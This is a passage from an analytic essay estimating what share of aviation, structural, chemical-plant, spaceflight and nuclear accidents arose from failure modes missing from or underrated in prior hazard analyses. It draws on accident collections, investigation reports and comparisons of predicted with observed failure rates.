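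Boeing had told airlines in 2011 about four failures of this ring on three other MD-11s. It judged that such a failure "would not result in a safety of flight condition" and called for visual checks every five years (Muntean and Skores, 2026, *NTSB investigators pinpoint failed aircraft part from UPS crash last year*). UPS never required the more detailed inspections that Boeing had recommended, and blames Boeing's judgement of the risk. At the NTSB's hearing in May 2026, Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged that they had misunderstood the risk. They had not realised that a broken bearing could then break the lugs that secure the engine to the wing (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*).

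McDonnell Douglas, the MD-11's original manufacturer, had apparently rated the failure correctly decades before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, who said that a 1980 bulletin from the company had called the failure of the ring a "safety of flight condition". But *A Systems Safety Look at UPS Flight 2976*, written by a systems safety engineer for AVweb, explains that when the MD-11 was certified in 1990, some of the lugs on its pylons were classed below the structure whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Engineers inspect this lower class less often. The bearing stayed in it even after other bearings had failed in service.

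Aviation Week reports that Boeing's flawed analysis of a 2002 incident hid the significance of nine later ones. Ten incidents without a crash were weaker evidence of safety than they might have seemed. Even if each had carried a 26% chance of bringing down the aircraft, the chance of no crash in all ten would have been about 5%. NASA had been confident in the space shuttle's O-rings because of a similar run of luck.

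After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 other MD-11s and found that three also had a faulty bearing, whose outer ring had moved out of place, according to Lee (2026) in *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs*.

The provisional code is "underrated" because Boeing had described the failure in its 2011 letter, and the failure mode "the bearing ring cracks" points to a detailed inspection and a new bearing as remedies. The letter is dated and explicit, so hindsight is less likely to have influenced this code than most. The NTSB (2026) has not yet determined the probable cause. As of July, its final report was expected in late 2026 or early 2027, and the code could change if the NTSB finds that something else broke first.

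### Shares from a selected set

The table counts each failure mode once, so Flight 585 shares a row with Flight 427, and the two MAX crashes share another.

| Accident | Failure mode | Best code | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAir 427 and United 585 | Rudder goes hard over | Underrated | Unlisted if the entry must describe the reversal |
| TWA 800 | Vapour in the tank explodes | Underrated | Unlisted if the entry must give the source of ignition |
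| Alaska 261 | All threads in the nut wear away | Unlisted | Underrated if somebody had analysed the longer intervals |
| Atlantic Southeast 2311 | Parts of the propeller control fail | Unlisted | An analysis that the rules did not require |
| American 587 | Pilot reverses the rudder at speed | Unlisted | Accepted if the 1997 letter counts |
| 737 MAX | Pilots do not correct MCAS in time | Unlisted | Underrated if the assessment covered late or wrong responses |
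| UPS 2976 | Bearing ring cracks and the engine comes off | Underrated | Unlisted if the entry must include the broken lugs |

Under this coding, the strict share is 0 out of 7, the standard share 4 out of 7 (57%) and the broad share 7 out of 7. The standard share falls to 2 out of 7 if the 1997 letter counts and the MAX assessment covered late responses, and rises to 7 out of 7 if every entry must include the exact path to the accident.

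The broad share of 100% is close to meaningless because the cases were not chosen at random. The NTSB chose its four accidents because each had raised doubts about certification, and the others are here because somebody later found fault with an assessment. Crashes in which an airline ignored a sound analysis had little chance of being included. The strict share of zero is a little more informative, since investigators have no obvious reason to avoid failure modes that nobody had ever described. But seven cases are too few to rule out a substantial share of accidents from such failure modes.

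The 24 fatal accidents from 1994 to 2001 were not selected in this way, and they put limits on the standard share. Under the codes above, two of them, Alaska 261 and American 587, are unlisted, and two are underrated. The share is 8% (2 of 24) if none of the other 20 came from an unlisted failure mode, and 92% (22 of 24) if all of them did. Leaving out accidents that had no relevant hazard analysis would keep the share within those limits. Weighting by deaths narrows the range to 30–69%, because the four coded accidents killed more people than the other 20 combined.

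## Counts from structural failures and chemical plant accidents

Researchers have compiled several collections of failures in construction and the chemical industry, some with hundreds of cases. A few separate failures that existing knowledge could not explain from those that it could, which makes them useful for estimating the strict share. They are less useful for the standard share, because they rarely state whether a structure or plant had a hazard analysis and what was in it.

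### Failures beyond existing knowledge

In *Human Factors in Civil and Geotechnical Engineering Failures*, Sowers (1993) evaluated about 500 failures, largely from his own unpublished investigations. He traced 58% to design, 38% to construction and 4% to operation. He also found that in 12% of cases the necessary technology didn't exist at the time, in 33% it existed but the people responsible didn't know about it, and in 55% they rejected it.

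Only the first group is likely to contain failure modes that nobody had described, so the strict share in this collection is probably no more than about 12%. It may be lower, because engineers sometimes know that something can fail before they can calculate or prevent it. Sampling error alone would give a range of about 9% to 15%, but the sample wasn't random. Clients may hire an outside expert mainly when a failure is puzzling, which would raise the share, or when they hope to prove negligence, which would lower it.

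The share of structural failures with causes missing from earlier hazard analyses depends on what counts as a hazard analysis. For many structures, engineers rely on building codes instead of doing a separate analysis. Duckenfield (2016), in *A Review of Structural Failures in Ireland*, notes that these codes often developed in response to failures that injured or killed people. For example, after a balcony collapse killed six people in Berkeley, California, in 2015, the city began requiring balcony inspections every three years. Such a code works as a shared list of failure modes, although Berkeley's rule applied only within the city.

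The unlisted share is closer to 12% if the code counts as the hazard analysis, because many of the failures that Sowers attributed to ignorance were then listed. It is closer to 45% (12% plus 33%) if only the designer's own work counts, because most of those failures were then unlisted. The remaining 55% could involve dangers that were either underrated or accepted. An engineer who skips a soil test because the ground looks firm has underrated the danger, but one who skips it because the client won't pay may have accepted it.

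Some failures fit all three of Sowers's groups. The St. Francis Dam near Los Angeles collapsed in 1928, days after its reservoir first filled completely, and killed at least 400 people. Alvi explains in *Human Factors in Dam Failures* that the ground conditions were uncertain partly because soil and rock mechanics was immature, which suggests absent technology. The chief engineer, William Mulholland, had no university training in engineering and had supervised only one earlier dam of this type, which suggests ignorance. The dam also had few protections against uplift (water pressure pushing it up from below), although many large dams of the time had them. Its builders also made it 20 feet taller than planned without widening it. Both decisions look more like rejection. A coder who had to choose one cause could defend any of the three, but the dam would count toward the strict share only if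 the coder chose absent technology.

Alvi argues that all dam failures ultimately come from human factors, because physical processes can't make mistakes. But he counts incomplete knowledge as a human limitation, so his 100% includes failures nobody could have foreseen. Sowers attributes 88% of failures to human shortcomings and leaves those cases out. Neither percentage is the share of failures that somebody had foreseen.

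Bea (2006), in *Reliability and Human Factors in Geotechnical Engineering*, explains that engineers had used reliability calculations to account for natural variation in the ground and errors in their models, but not for uncertainties from people, organisations and missing knowledge. If Sowers's collection is typical, the calculations left out the main sources of failure.

Duckenfield found no new type of failure in 32 Irish cases. He collected examples over a career of more than 40 years, some as an expert witness, and interviewed other senior engineers about theirs. Zero out of 32 gives a 95% interval of 0% to 11% for the strict share. If the true share were 12%, as in Sowers's collection, a random sample of 32 would have about a 1 in 60 chance of containing no such failures.

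But the Irish sample wasn't random either, because Duckenfield chose the 32 cases from a longer list for their good technical details and interesting lessons. He also notes that Irish structures tend to be smaller than those elsewhere and use fewer new techniques and materials. Downer's theory predicts a low strict share in such an industry, since he expects false engineering beliefs to cause accidents mainly in new technology.

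Duckenfield says that no failure was new, because contemporary structural theory can explain them all. This is a weaker test than the code "unknown" requires, because engineers can often explain a failure that nobody had described beforehand. Hatamura (2005), in *Structure and Expression of Failure Knowledge Database*, makes this distinction for a Japanese government database of failures in mechanical engineering, materials, chemical plants and civil engineering. One of the database's ten main categories of cause, "Unknown Cause", covers both phenomena that nobody could have foreseen with current knowledge and phenomena that current knowledge can explain but that nobody had reported or experienced in that context. The rental cars that wouldn't start after a ferry crossing might belong in the second group, since their failure involved no new physics.

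Counting the cases in both groups would give a figure close to the strict share. The figure could be slightly too high, because someone may have predicted a failure on paper before anyone experienced it. Coders could also put the wrong cases in the category. Hatamura places it under the heading "Nobody is Responsible", so a coder who sympathises with the engineers or works for the company has a reason to choose it.

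### Three sources on the same industry

In *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, the Dutch researchers Terwel, Boot and Nelisse (2014) showed how much the results of a count can depend on its source. They compared three collections of cases, 741 in total: one from articles in a building-industry newspaper, one from a confidential system for reporting mistakes, and one from the decisions of an arbitration institute for construction disputes.

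| | Newspaper articles | Confidential reports | Arbitration decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 401 | 189 | 151 |
| Main cause in the design phase | 15% | 61% | 26% |
| Main cause in the construction phase | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| Cases with damage | Over 90% | 16% | Over 90% |
| Deaths | 43 | 0 | 1 |

The share of cases that began in design is four times as high in the confidential reports as in the newspaper. Most of the confidential reports came from building inspectors and structural engineers, who often found mistakes before the structure was in use. The newspaper mostly covered collapses and other damage, and arbitrators hear only disputes that somebody finds worth pursuing. The original researchers had defined failure differently, so Terwel and colleagues adjusted some categories to make the three sets more comparable.

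Averaging the three sources doesn't solve this problem, because nobody knows which mixture of sources would match the real population of failures. Terwel and colleagues give an average of about 35% for the design phase, which counts each source equally. Counting each case with a known phase equally gives about 32%, but that figure depends on how many articles a researcher happened to find. With ten times as many newspaper cases, it would be about 18%. By one estimate, people in the Dutch building industry make 20,000 mistakes a year, so 741 cases over more than 20 years are a tiny selection, although most mistakes presumably never cause a failure.

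None of these percentages measures how many failures were unforeseen. In the newspaper collection, 17% of cases with a known type of error fall under "force majeure and other", but a storm can be beyond anyone's control without being a new failure mode. In another 128 cases, the type of error is unknown because the articles didn't contain enough information to classify it. Duckenfield describes an older list, by the Swiss engineer Edouard Elskes, of 42 iron bridges that collapsed between 1852 and 1893. Elskes attributed 11 of the collapses (26%) to insufficient strength with no other recognisable cause. Those bridges may have failed in ways that engineers already understood but couldn't identify from the wreckage.

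In 2003, five balconies fell from a new apartment building in Maastricht and killed two people. The designers had moved a supporting column towards the edge of the balconies, so it rested on a small concrete ridge, and the lowest slab was later made thinner to save money. Workers noticed cracks and added a steel support, but the ridge failed anyway. A court fined the responsible engineer €22,500 because nobody had properly checked the ridge or investigated further after the cracks appeared. "Unknown" would be a poor code for this failure because workers had noticed the cracks. To choose another code, a coder would need to know whether a hazard analysis had covered the ridge. "Underrated" would fit if one had, and "unanalysed" if the building had no relevant analysis.

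In 2011, part of a stadium roof collapsed during construction in Enschede and killed two people. The Dutch Safety Board found that the main structure hadn't been completed or stabilised before workers began adding the roof covering and other loads. Because the causes repeated those of earlier failures, the Board doubted that the industry was learning from them. This repetition is good evidence that the failure mode was already known, but it can't show whether the builders had considered the danger for this roof.

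One of the best-known collections of failures is Matousek and Schneider's 1976 study. According to Terwel and colleagues, it drew 800 cases from insurance companies and concluded that effective control could have prevented many of them. But a preventable failure was not necessarily listed in a hazard analysis, since an independent engineer who checks the calculations may catch a mistake that was left out of the analysis.

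### Chemical reactions that were already in the literature

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) contains the most useful count for the chemical industry. The Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, searched more than 40 sources for uncontrolled chemical reactions that had serious consequences. It found 167 in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. The count excludes transport, pipelines, laboratories, explosives factories and ordinary fires.

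More than 90% of these incidents involved hazards documented in literature available to the industry, so at most 16 of the 167 could have come from undocumented hazards. Companies may have known about some of those hazards too, so the share of incidents that came from unknown hazards could be well below 10%.

However, the Board's figure may include documents published after the accident. In February 1999, a tank of hydroxylamine exploded at Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania while the company was making its first full-scale batch. Five people died. The last recorded concentration was 86%, and the Board cites research from 2001 showing that the chemical can explode at 85%. The general danger was already known, because the 1992 workplace safety rule listed hydroxylamine as highly hazardous. For a less familiar chemical, a coder who used the later research would record a failure mode that was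 unknown at the time as one that was known but left out of the hazard analysis.

The strict share could also be higher than 10% because it excludes accidents that had no hazard analysis. Over half of the incidents involved chemicals that the federal process safety rules didn't cover, so many of the sites may never have done one. If only the other incidents, at most 83, had an analysis and they included all 16 with undocumented hazards, the strict share would be at least 19%. It would be zero if all 16 happened at sites without an analysis.

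Using a different hazard list almost reverses the result for the same 167 incidents. The workplace safety rule selected reactive chemicals that the National Fire Protection Association rated 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 (stable) to 4 (most unstable). Only 10% of the incidents involved chemicals with those ratings, and about 60% involved chemicals rated 0 or not rated at all. If the high ratings are treated as the industry's hazard list, 90% of the incidents were missing from it, compared with fewer than 10% when the published literature is used.

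The ratings performed badly because the association had designed them for firefighters. They describe how unstable a substance is by itself but don't cover its reactions with other chemicals, except water. But 36% of the incidents came from incompatible chemicals. At the Whitehall Leather Company in Michigan, a night supervisor who had only ever received "pickle acid" told a driver to unload sodium hydrosulfide into the acid tank. The mixture gave off hydrogen sulfide, which killed the driver. Neither chemical was rated by the fire association or listed in the workplace safety rule.

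A 1995 explosion at Napp Technologies in New Jersey killed five people. The reacting materials included aluminium powder and sodium hydrosulfite, which the fire association had rated 1 and 2. It had not rated the mixture, but the company that hired Napp to make the product had supplied a safety data sheet that rated the mixture 3. Somebody had therefore recognised the danger, which counts against the code "unknown". Choosing between the other codes would require Napp's own analysis.

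The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had information on causes for only 20% of the 167 incidents, or about 33. More than 60% of those involved inadequate hazard identification or evaluation practices. This category covers both hazards that a company never identified and hazards it misjudged, and it can include companies that did no analysis, so the figure is closest to a broad share that also counts unanalysed accidents. For about 20 cases out of 33, the 95% interval is 44% to 75%.

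That interval applies only if the 33 incidents resemble the rest. The proportion for the whole collection could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 134 involved poor identification or evaluation, to 92%, if all of them did. The incidents with causal information may well be unusual, because somebody decided they were worth investigating.

### Hazard analyses after an accident

Investigation reports are more likely than accident databases to describe the hazard analysis itself. Kaszniak (2010), in *Oversights and omissions in process hazard analyses*, uses the Board's investigations to show what companies did wrong. He argues that some failed to apply the methods and others misapplied them, which left hazards "either undetected or unappreciated". The undetected hazards could be unlisted or unanalysed, and the unappreciated ones were probably underrated. His examples are good evidence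 that these problems occur, but they don't give the proportion of accidents in each group.

In *Process Safety Incidents*, Baybutt (2016) looked for common problems in 68 of the Board's completed investigations and 12 other well-known accidents. He found deficiencies in every case where a company had done a hazard analysis. Some analyses hadn't identified the accident, and others relied on safeguards that were too general or depended on people following procedures. Baybutt doesn't separately count the analyses that hadn't identified the accident, so the 100% figure can't be used as a standard share. It can't be used as a broad share either, because an analysis may have a deficiency unrelated to the failure mode that caused the accident.

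Investigators who know how an accident happened can probably find fault with almost any hazard analysis. It would help to compare the analysis with those from similar plants that had no accident, as the National Academies recommend when the events before a chemical release look obvious in retrospect. If analysts at the similar plants also failed to anticipate those events, investigators should be wary of hindsight bias. The case that analysts at the damaged plant should have anticipated the events is stronger if their counterparts did.

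Baybutt's other results suggest where hazard analyses may have gaps. Non-routine operations contributed to 62% of the 68 incidents, and he recommends that hazard analyses cover them directly. Problems with process changes occurred in 34%, and problems related to previous incidents in 32%. If the last group consists of accidents at companies that hadn't learned from similar events, about 22 of the 68 can't have come from unknown failure modes. Baybutt works for a consultancy that sells hazard analysis training and software, so he has an interest in concluding that companies need to do these analyses better.

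Only 28 of the 68 incidents happened in processes covered by the workplace safety rule, which requires a hazard analysis. If only those 28 had an analysis, and half of them came from unlisted failure modes, the standard share, which counts only analysed accidents, would be 50% (14 of 28). A researcher who also counted the 40 unanalysed accidents as coming from unlisted failure modes would report 79% (54 of 68). How unanalysed accidents are counted could therefore affect the result more than any disagreement about individual codes.

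*Some Observations about Major Chemical Accidents from Recent CSB Investigations* (Visscher, 2008) describes several accidents that can be coded at least roughly. Visscher was a member of the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) but was giving his own views. At West Pharmaceutical, which made rubber stoppers, plastic dust collected above a suspended ceiling and exploded in 2003, killing six workers. Dust explosions were a well-known hazard, but the people who knew about the dust didn't know it could explode, and the material's safety data sheet contained no warning. The accident is best coded as "unlisted" if the plant had a relevant hazard analysis and "unanalysed" if it didn't.

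In 2006 a small North Carolina company increased the size of a batch of paint additive and put all of one ingredient into the reactor at the start. The reaction released heat at least 2.3 times as fast as usual, faster than the cooling system could remove it. Flammable vapour leaked out and exploded, killing one worker. The company had not fully calculated the effect of its changes. An earlier analysis of the normal recipe might have listed a loss of cooling, but the safeguard for that would have been a backup pump, which would not have controlled such a fast reaction. Under the control-based rule, the accident would therefore count as unlisted unless the analysis also covered changes to the recipe.

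Before the 2004 explosion at a Formosa Plastics plant, an operator who had been cleaning one reactor went to another by mistake and tried to open its drain valve. An interlock kept the valve shut because that reactor was running, but he bypassed it with an emergency override. Vinyl chloride escaped and exploded, killing five workers. The interlock suggests that somebody had considered the valve being opened at the wrong time. How the accident is coded depends on whether the hazard analysis also considered misuse of the override, and how dangerous the analysts thought that misuse was.

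Wang, Henriksen and colleagues (2021) compiled 79 serious incidents from the Board's reports and companies' own records in *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents*. The American Chemistry Council, an industry association, sponsored the study. The three most common contributing factors were design, preventive maintenance, and safeguards and controls. Hazard analysis was a separate factor, which covered both plants without an analysis and plants with an inadequate one. Even an exact percentage for that factor would therefore include accidents at plants with no analysis as well as accidents where the analysis omitted or underrated the failure mode.

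### How an accident gets into a collection

An accident's chance of appearing in each source may be related to whether anyone foresaw it. Insurance files contain failures that led to a claim, so they can miss those that fell outside a policy or cost too little to claim for. Newspapers are more likely to report dramatic events. Confidential reporting systems can include near misses, but engineers can report only mistakes they recognise, so these systems are probably poor at capturing failure modes that nobody has described.

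The Chemical Safety Board chooses which accidents to investigate mainly by severity. According to Visscher, its staff monitored more than 6,000 news sources and received daily reports from two government bodies. They scored serious accidents by deaths, injuries, effects on the community, property damage, public interest and potential lessons. In the years before 2008, they considered 15 to 20 incidents and investigated about 10. Scoring public interest and potential lessons could favour surprising accidents, but scoring severity could favour sites with poor controls against familiar hazards.

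A researcher can estimate how much this kind of selection would matter. Let $p$ be the true share of unforeseen accidents, and suppose a source is $r$ times as likely to include an unforeseen accident as a foreseen one. The share in the collection will be

$$\frac{rp}{rp + 1-p}$$

If 10% of all accidents are unforeseen, a source that is twice as likely to include an unforeseen accident as a foreseen one will give a figure of 18%. A source that is four times as likely will give 31%, and one that is half as likely will give 5%. Collecting more accidents from the same source makes its figure more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 10%.

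The choice of which accidents to count can also create an apparent trend. Visscher compares the Board's recent cases with 14 major accidents between 1987 and 1991, all at large chemical or oil and gas companies. Most of the accidents the Board investigated between 2002 and 2007 happened at small chemical companies or at businesses in other industries that used chemicals. Large companies may have improved, but the earlier list came from a newspaper article about petrochemical disasters, which would probably have left out accidents at other kinds of companies, such as one that made rubber stoppers.

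Government databases also miss incidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found 70% of its 167 incidents in the workplace safety agency's database, which concentrated on injured workers and on incidents the agency had chosen to inspect. Of the incidents from June 1994 to June 1999, companies had reported only 25% to the Environmental Protection Agency, largely because its rules covered only listed toxic and flammable chemicals.

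European databases are also hard to use for this purpose. In 2002, the British safety regulator's database held about 7,000 incidents from around the world but lacked detailed descriptions of their causes. Another, run by the Institution of Chemical Engineers in Britain, had 12,000 incidents and recorded lessons for about a quarter of them. According to Wang and colleagues, the European Union's eMARS database and several others still have shortcomings in scope, reporting and upkeep, and none has everything needed to analyse all serious incidents by industry within a country.

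A Dutch collection that Wang and colleagues describe looks more promising. The country's public health institute used the same technique to examine each of 326 incidents involving hazardous substances. About 97% came under the EU's directive on major accident hazards. A researcher would still have to obtain the sites' hazard analyses and compare them with the incidents, but would start with a defined group of regulated sites instead of a list of famous disasters.

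### The share that each count measures

The table translates the main results into the three shares where possible. The translations are approximate, because none of the researchers used these codes.

| Collection | Cases | What the researchers counted | Result | Closest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sowers | About 500 | Necessary technology did not exist | 12% | Strict |
| Sowers | About 500 | Technology did not exist or people did not know about it | 45% | Standard, if building codes do not count as hazard analyses |
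| Duckenfield | 32 | New type of failure | 0% | Strict |
| U.S. Chemical Safety Board | 167 | Hazard not documented in public literature | Under 10% | Strict, if all the sites had an analysis |
| U.S. Chemical Safety Board | About 33 | Poor identification or evaluation of hazards | Over 60% | Broad, with unanalysed accidents added |
| Baybutt | Cases with a hazard analysis, among 80 | Any deficiency in the analysis | 100% | None |
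| Terwel and colleagues | 741 | Main cause in the design phase | 15% to 61%, depending on the source | None |
| Matousek and Schneider | 800 | Effective control could have prevented the failure | Many | None |

The three results for the strict share are fairly similar, although they come from different industries and different kinds of sources. This similarity makes a high strict share less likely, at least for ordinary structures and chemical plants. But all three researchers already knew how the failures had happened when they judged what people could have known beforehand, so they may share a hindsight bias. If they recognised only 60% of the truly unknown failure modes and never mislabelled a known one, a reported share of 10% would mean a true share of about 17%.

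Sowers's 45% is the only figure for the standard share, and it counts an engineer's ignorance as an omission from a hazard analysis, even though there may have been no analysis. A direct count would start with plants that were legally required to have an analysis, such as the 28 in Baybutt's set, and check whether each analysis listed the failure mode that caused the accident. A sample of 28 would give only a rough estimate. If the failure mode were missing from 14 of the analyses, the 95% interval would be about 33% to 67%.

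## Predicted and observed failure rates

Researchers can also estimate how much hazard analyses leave out by comparing predicted and observed failure rates, which doesn't require coding any accidents. If a PRA predicts one loss in 100 flights and the vehicle crashes once in 20, either the extra losses are bad luck or the analysis omitted or underestimated some risk. Engineers working for NASA have used this comparison to decide how much safety margin a new spacecraft needs. It puts the share of risk missing from the analysis much higher than the accident collections do, often between two thirds and nine tenths.

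### From a ratio to a share

Benjamin and colleagues call the missing part UU risk, which is risk that is unknown or underappreciated. Let $P_K$ be the probability of a loss from the scenarios in the PRA, as the PRA rates them, and $P_T$ the true probability of a loss from any cause. If $K = P_T / P_K$, the missing share of the risk is

$$\frac{P_T - P_K}{P_T} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}$$

In the example, $K$ is 5 and the missing share is 80%. A $K$ of 2 gives 50% and a $K$ of 10 gives 90%, so the share is very sensitive to $K$ when $K$ is small but hardly changes when $K$ is large. If $K$ is below 1, the PRA overestimated the risk and the formula gives a negative share.

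This comes closest to the broad share, because UU risk includes underrated failure modes as well as missing ones. The two still differ slightly. If a PRA gives a failure mode a probability of 1 in 1,000 when the true figure is 1 in 100, an accident from that mode would count fully towards the broad share, but this method would treat only nine tenths of the mode's risk as missing.

### The Space Shuttle

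NASA had no full PRA of the shuttle when it started flying. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, the agency relied mainly on FMEA. Several people did estimate the chance of losing a crew, and Benjamin and colleagues list their results:

| Date | Basis | Chance of losing the crew on a flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | A similar approach with more use of data | About 1 in 35 |
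| 1995 | NASA's first in-house PRA, with limited scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | A similar analysis, never published | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010 | Full PRAs after the Columbia accident | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

NASA's director of shuttle operations said in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* that the agency had estimated the shuttle's failure rate at 1 in 10,000 before Challenger.

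In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), a NASA analyst used the latest PRA model, which included the lessons from 30 years of flying, to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. The recalculated chance of losing the first flight was 1 in 12. By that figure, the optimistic end of the 1982 estimate was too low by a factor of more than 800, and the 1983 estimate by a factor of about 3.

To calculate $K$, Benjamin and colleagues also needed the risk that a good PRA would have predicted before the accidents. One of them edited Hamlin's model as if neither accident had happened, giving debris strikes and booster failures the low probabilities that NASA assigned them at the end of the programme. Before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, the total risk was about 5 times the known risk, so the missing share was 80%. Before the 87th flight, the total was about 3 times the known risk, so the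 missing share was 67%.

The flight record can't confirm these figures. If the risk before Challenger was 1 in 10 per flight, as the model suggests, there was a 27% chance of losing at most one of the first 25 flights. If the risk was a fifth of that, or 1 in 50, there was a 40% chance of losing at least one. A single loss in 25 flights would not be surprising at either level of risk, so the support for a $K$ of 5 comes almost entirely from the model.

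The edited baseline is also questionable because it is valid only if an analyst in the early 1980s would have rated the booster as reliable as NASA did decades later, after redesigning it. Engineers had been writing memos about its joints since 1977, and an analyst who had read them might have assigned a much higher risk. With the 1983 estimate as the baseline, $K$ would be about 3 instead of 5.

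Other parts of the baseline may be too high, because they include risks that nobody had identified before the first flight. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, describes one. In September 1981, the crew of the second flight were practising an emergency landing in a simulator when all four main flight computers locked up. The first flight had carried the same software error. It would have been triggered only if two engines had failed and then the third within about a second and a half. In the simulator, the backup system took over successfully. Hamlin's model gave software errors a 1 in 600 chance of destroying the first flight. Counting that risk as "missing" instead of "known" would raise $K$ for the flight only from about 3.5 to 3.8.

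### Rockets and other new equipment

Rockets fail often enough to provide larger samples. Benjamin and colleagues collected data on launches of 19 systems between 1957 and 1999. Fifteen of these had flown at least five times, and 21 of their first 75 launches (five each) failed (28%). Across all 19 systems, 251 of 3,665 launches failed (7%), so the early failure rate was about four times the overall rate.

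That comparison probably exaggerates how much a typical rocket improved. The Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which Benjamin and colleagues treat as one system, made 43% of all the launches, so their good later record lowers the overall failure rate. If each of the 14 systems that flew more than five times is given equal weight, the failure rate fell by a factor of 3, from 27% in the first five launches to about 9% afterwards.

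For three systems, Benjamin and colleagues estimated $K$ from the way the failure rate fell. They took the initial rate from the first ten failures, which for the American Atlas rocket came within 19 launches, a rate of 53%. They then divided the later improvement between the discovery of UU risks and the reduction of known ones. Soyuz and Molniya improved by a factor of about 20, and they attributed a factor of 10 to UU risks and a factor of 2 to known risks. This gives a $K$ of 10, which means that 90% of the initial risk was missing. $K$ was about 3 for Atlas (67% missing) and about 1 for Delta, another American rocket (0% missing).

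Most of the programmes never had a PRA, and none of the early ones did, so the known risk in these ratios is estimated from the failure record rather than predicted beforehand. If reductions in known risk accounted for a factor of 4 in the improvement of Soyuz and Molniya, $K$ would be 5 and the missing share 80%.

Delta's result is also less impressive than it looks. Its engineers started from an older rocket, Thor, which had failed on 5 of 10 launches in its first year, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor's failures, rather than a better hazard analysis, had therefore already revealed many of the missing failure modes.

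Early failures can also come from poor manufacturing. If a factory makes bad valves in its first year, they may fail in the ways the FMEA lists, but more often than expected. $K$ would then be high even though the list of failure modes was complete.

Two older data sets on reliability growth, the improvement of equipment as engineers find and fix its faults, give similar ratios. In a 1964 study of electrical power and aircraft systems, the initial risk was up to 12 times the mature risk. For US Army equipment such as helicopters, missiles and radar, it was up to 6 times. Benjamin and colleagues halved both figures to allow for better technology, because the shuttle's known risks had roughly halved. This gave values of 6 and 3 for $K$. It is unclear why a factor from the shuttle should apply to Army radar, and both values are based on the highest ratios rather than typical ones.

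Benjamin and colleagues also found that a new vehicle's total risk falls by half about every 40 flights, because engineers fix each problem once it has caused a failure. In Hamlin's results, the shuttle's risk changed less smoothly. It barely fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody dealt with the main sources of risk. It then fell by about 40% with the redesign after Challenger, rose by about 80% when NASA changed how it applied the tank's foam, and fell by about 35% after Columbia.

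### Nuclear reactors

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that an American reactor would suffer a core melt once in 20,000 years of operation. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had operated for a total of 15,080 years, so the study's rate implies about 0.75 accidents. Benjamin and colleagues counted three, so $K$ is about 4 and the missing share is 75%.

Three accidents are too few to estimate the ratio $K$ precisely. Its 95% interval is roughly 0.8 to 12, so the missing share could be anything from zero to about 91%. The study also didn't cover reactors like Chernobyl's, so part of the gap comes from applying an American estimate to the whole world.

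Benjamin and colleagues suggest that $K$ was initially as high as 10, because two of the accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years. But that period ends soon after the second accident, which makes the rate look as high as possible. The period up to just before Fukushima contains the same two accidents in about 14,000 reactor-years, which would give a $K$ of about 3.

The estimated missing share depends as much on which predicted rate is used as on the small number of accidents. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) report in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* that PRAs of individual plants usually estimate between 1 core-damage accident in 10,000 years and 1 in 100,000. Over 15,080 reactor-years, those rates imply 1.5 accidents or 0.15, so three accidents would give a $K$ of 2 or 20 and a missing share of 50% or 95%. Sornette and colleagues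 also compare their count of two to four large radioactive releases with an expected 0.1. They warn that the numbers are too small for broad conclusions.

To get more data, they turned to 99 nuclear incidents between 1952 and 2009 that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. Very expensive incidents were much more common than PRAs from the 1970s had predicted, and the predicted frequency of losses above $1 billion was about 100 times too low. That would mean a $K$ of 100 and a missing share of 99%, but the incidents happened at many kinds of nuclear facility, while the predictions were for power reactors.

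A PRA can also be wrong by a factor of 100 even if it includes every failure mode. Sornette and colleagues model an accident as a cascade, in which each stage may lead to a worse one. Suppose an accident starts with $1 million of damage, and each stage has a 20% chance of leading to another that does ten times as much. (These figures are invented, but they produce about the same spread of losses as the real incidents.) About 1 accident in 125 will go through three more stages and cost more than $1 billion. An analyst who listed every stage but put the chance of getting worse at 4.3% instead of 20% would expect only 1 in about 12,500. An error of less than a factor of 5 at each stage multiplies to a factor of about 100 over three stages.

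Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) report in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* that PRA specialists explain the gap by saying that the method is sound but analysts often apply it only to normal operation or to failures that start inside the plant. If so, a PRA with a wider scope could have included many of the missing accidents. Those accidents would still count as unlisted, like others outside an analysis's scope.

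Wheatley and colleagues also expanded the data to 174 incidents and found that Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of the total damage. The share of nuclear losses from missing failure modes therefore depends mostly on whether Fukushima's failure mode is classed as missing or as listed but underrated. If it was underrated, missing modes account for at most about 40% of the losses, even though they may account for two of the three core-melt accidents.

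| System | Basis for the estimate | $K$ | Missing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle before flight 25 | Later PRA, with and without the lessons of the accidents | 5 | 80% |
| Shuttle before flight 87 | The same | 3 | 67% |
| Soyuz and Molniya | Fall in the failure rate | 10 | 90% |
| Atlas | Fall in the failure rate | 3 | 67% |
| Delta | Fall in the failure rate | 1 | 0% |
| Hydro-mechanical devices | Fall in the failure rate, halved | Up to 6 | Up to 83% |
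| US Army equipment | Fall in the failure rate, halved | Up to 3 | Up to 67% |
| Reactors | Accidents compared with the Reactor Safety Study | 4 | 75% |

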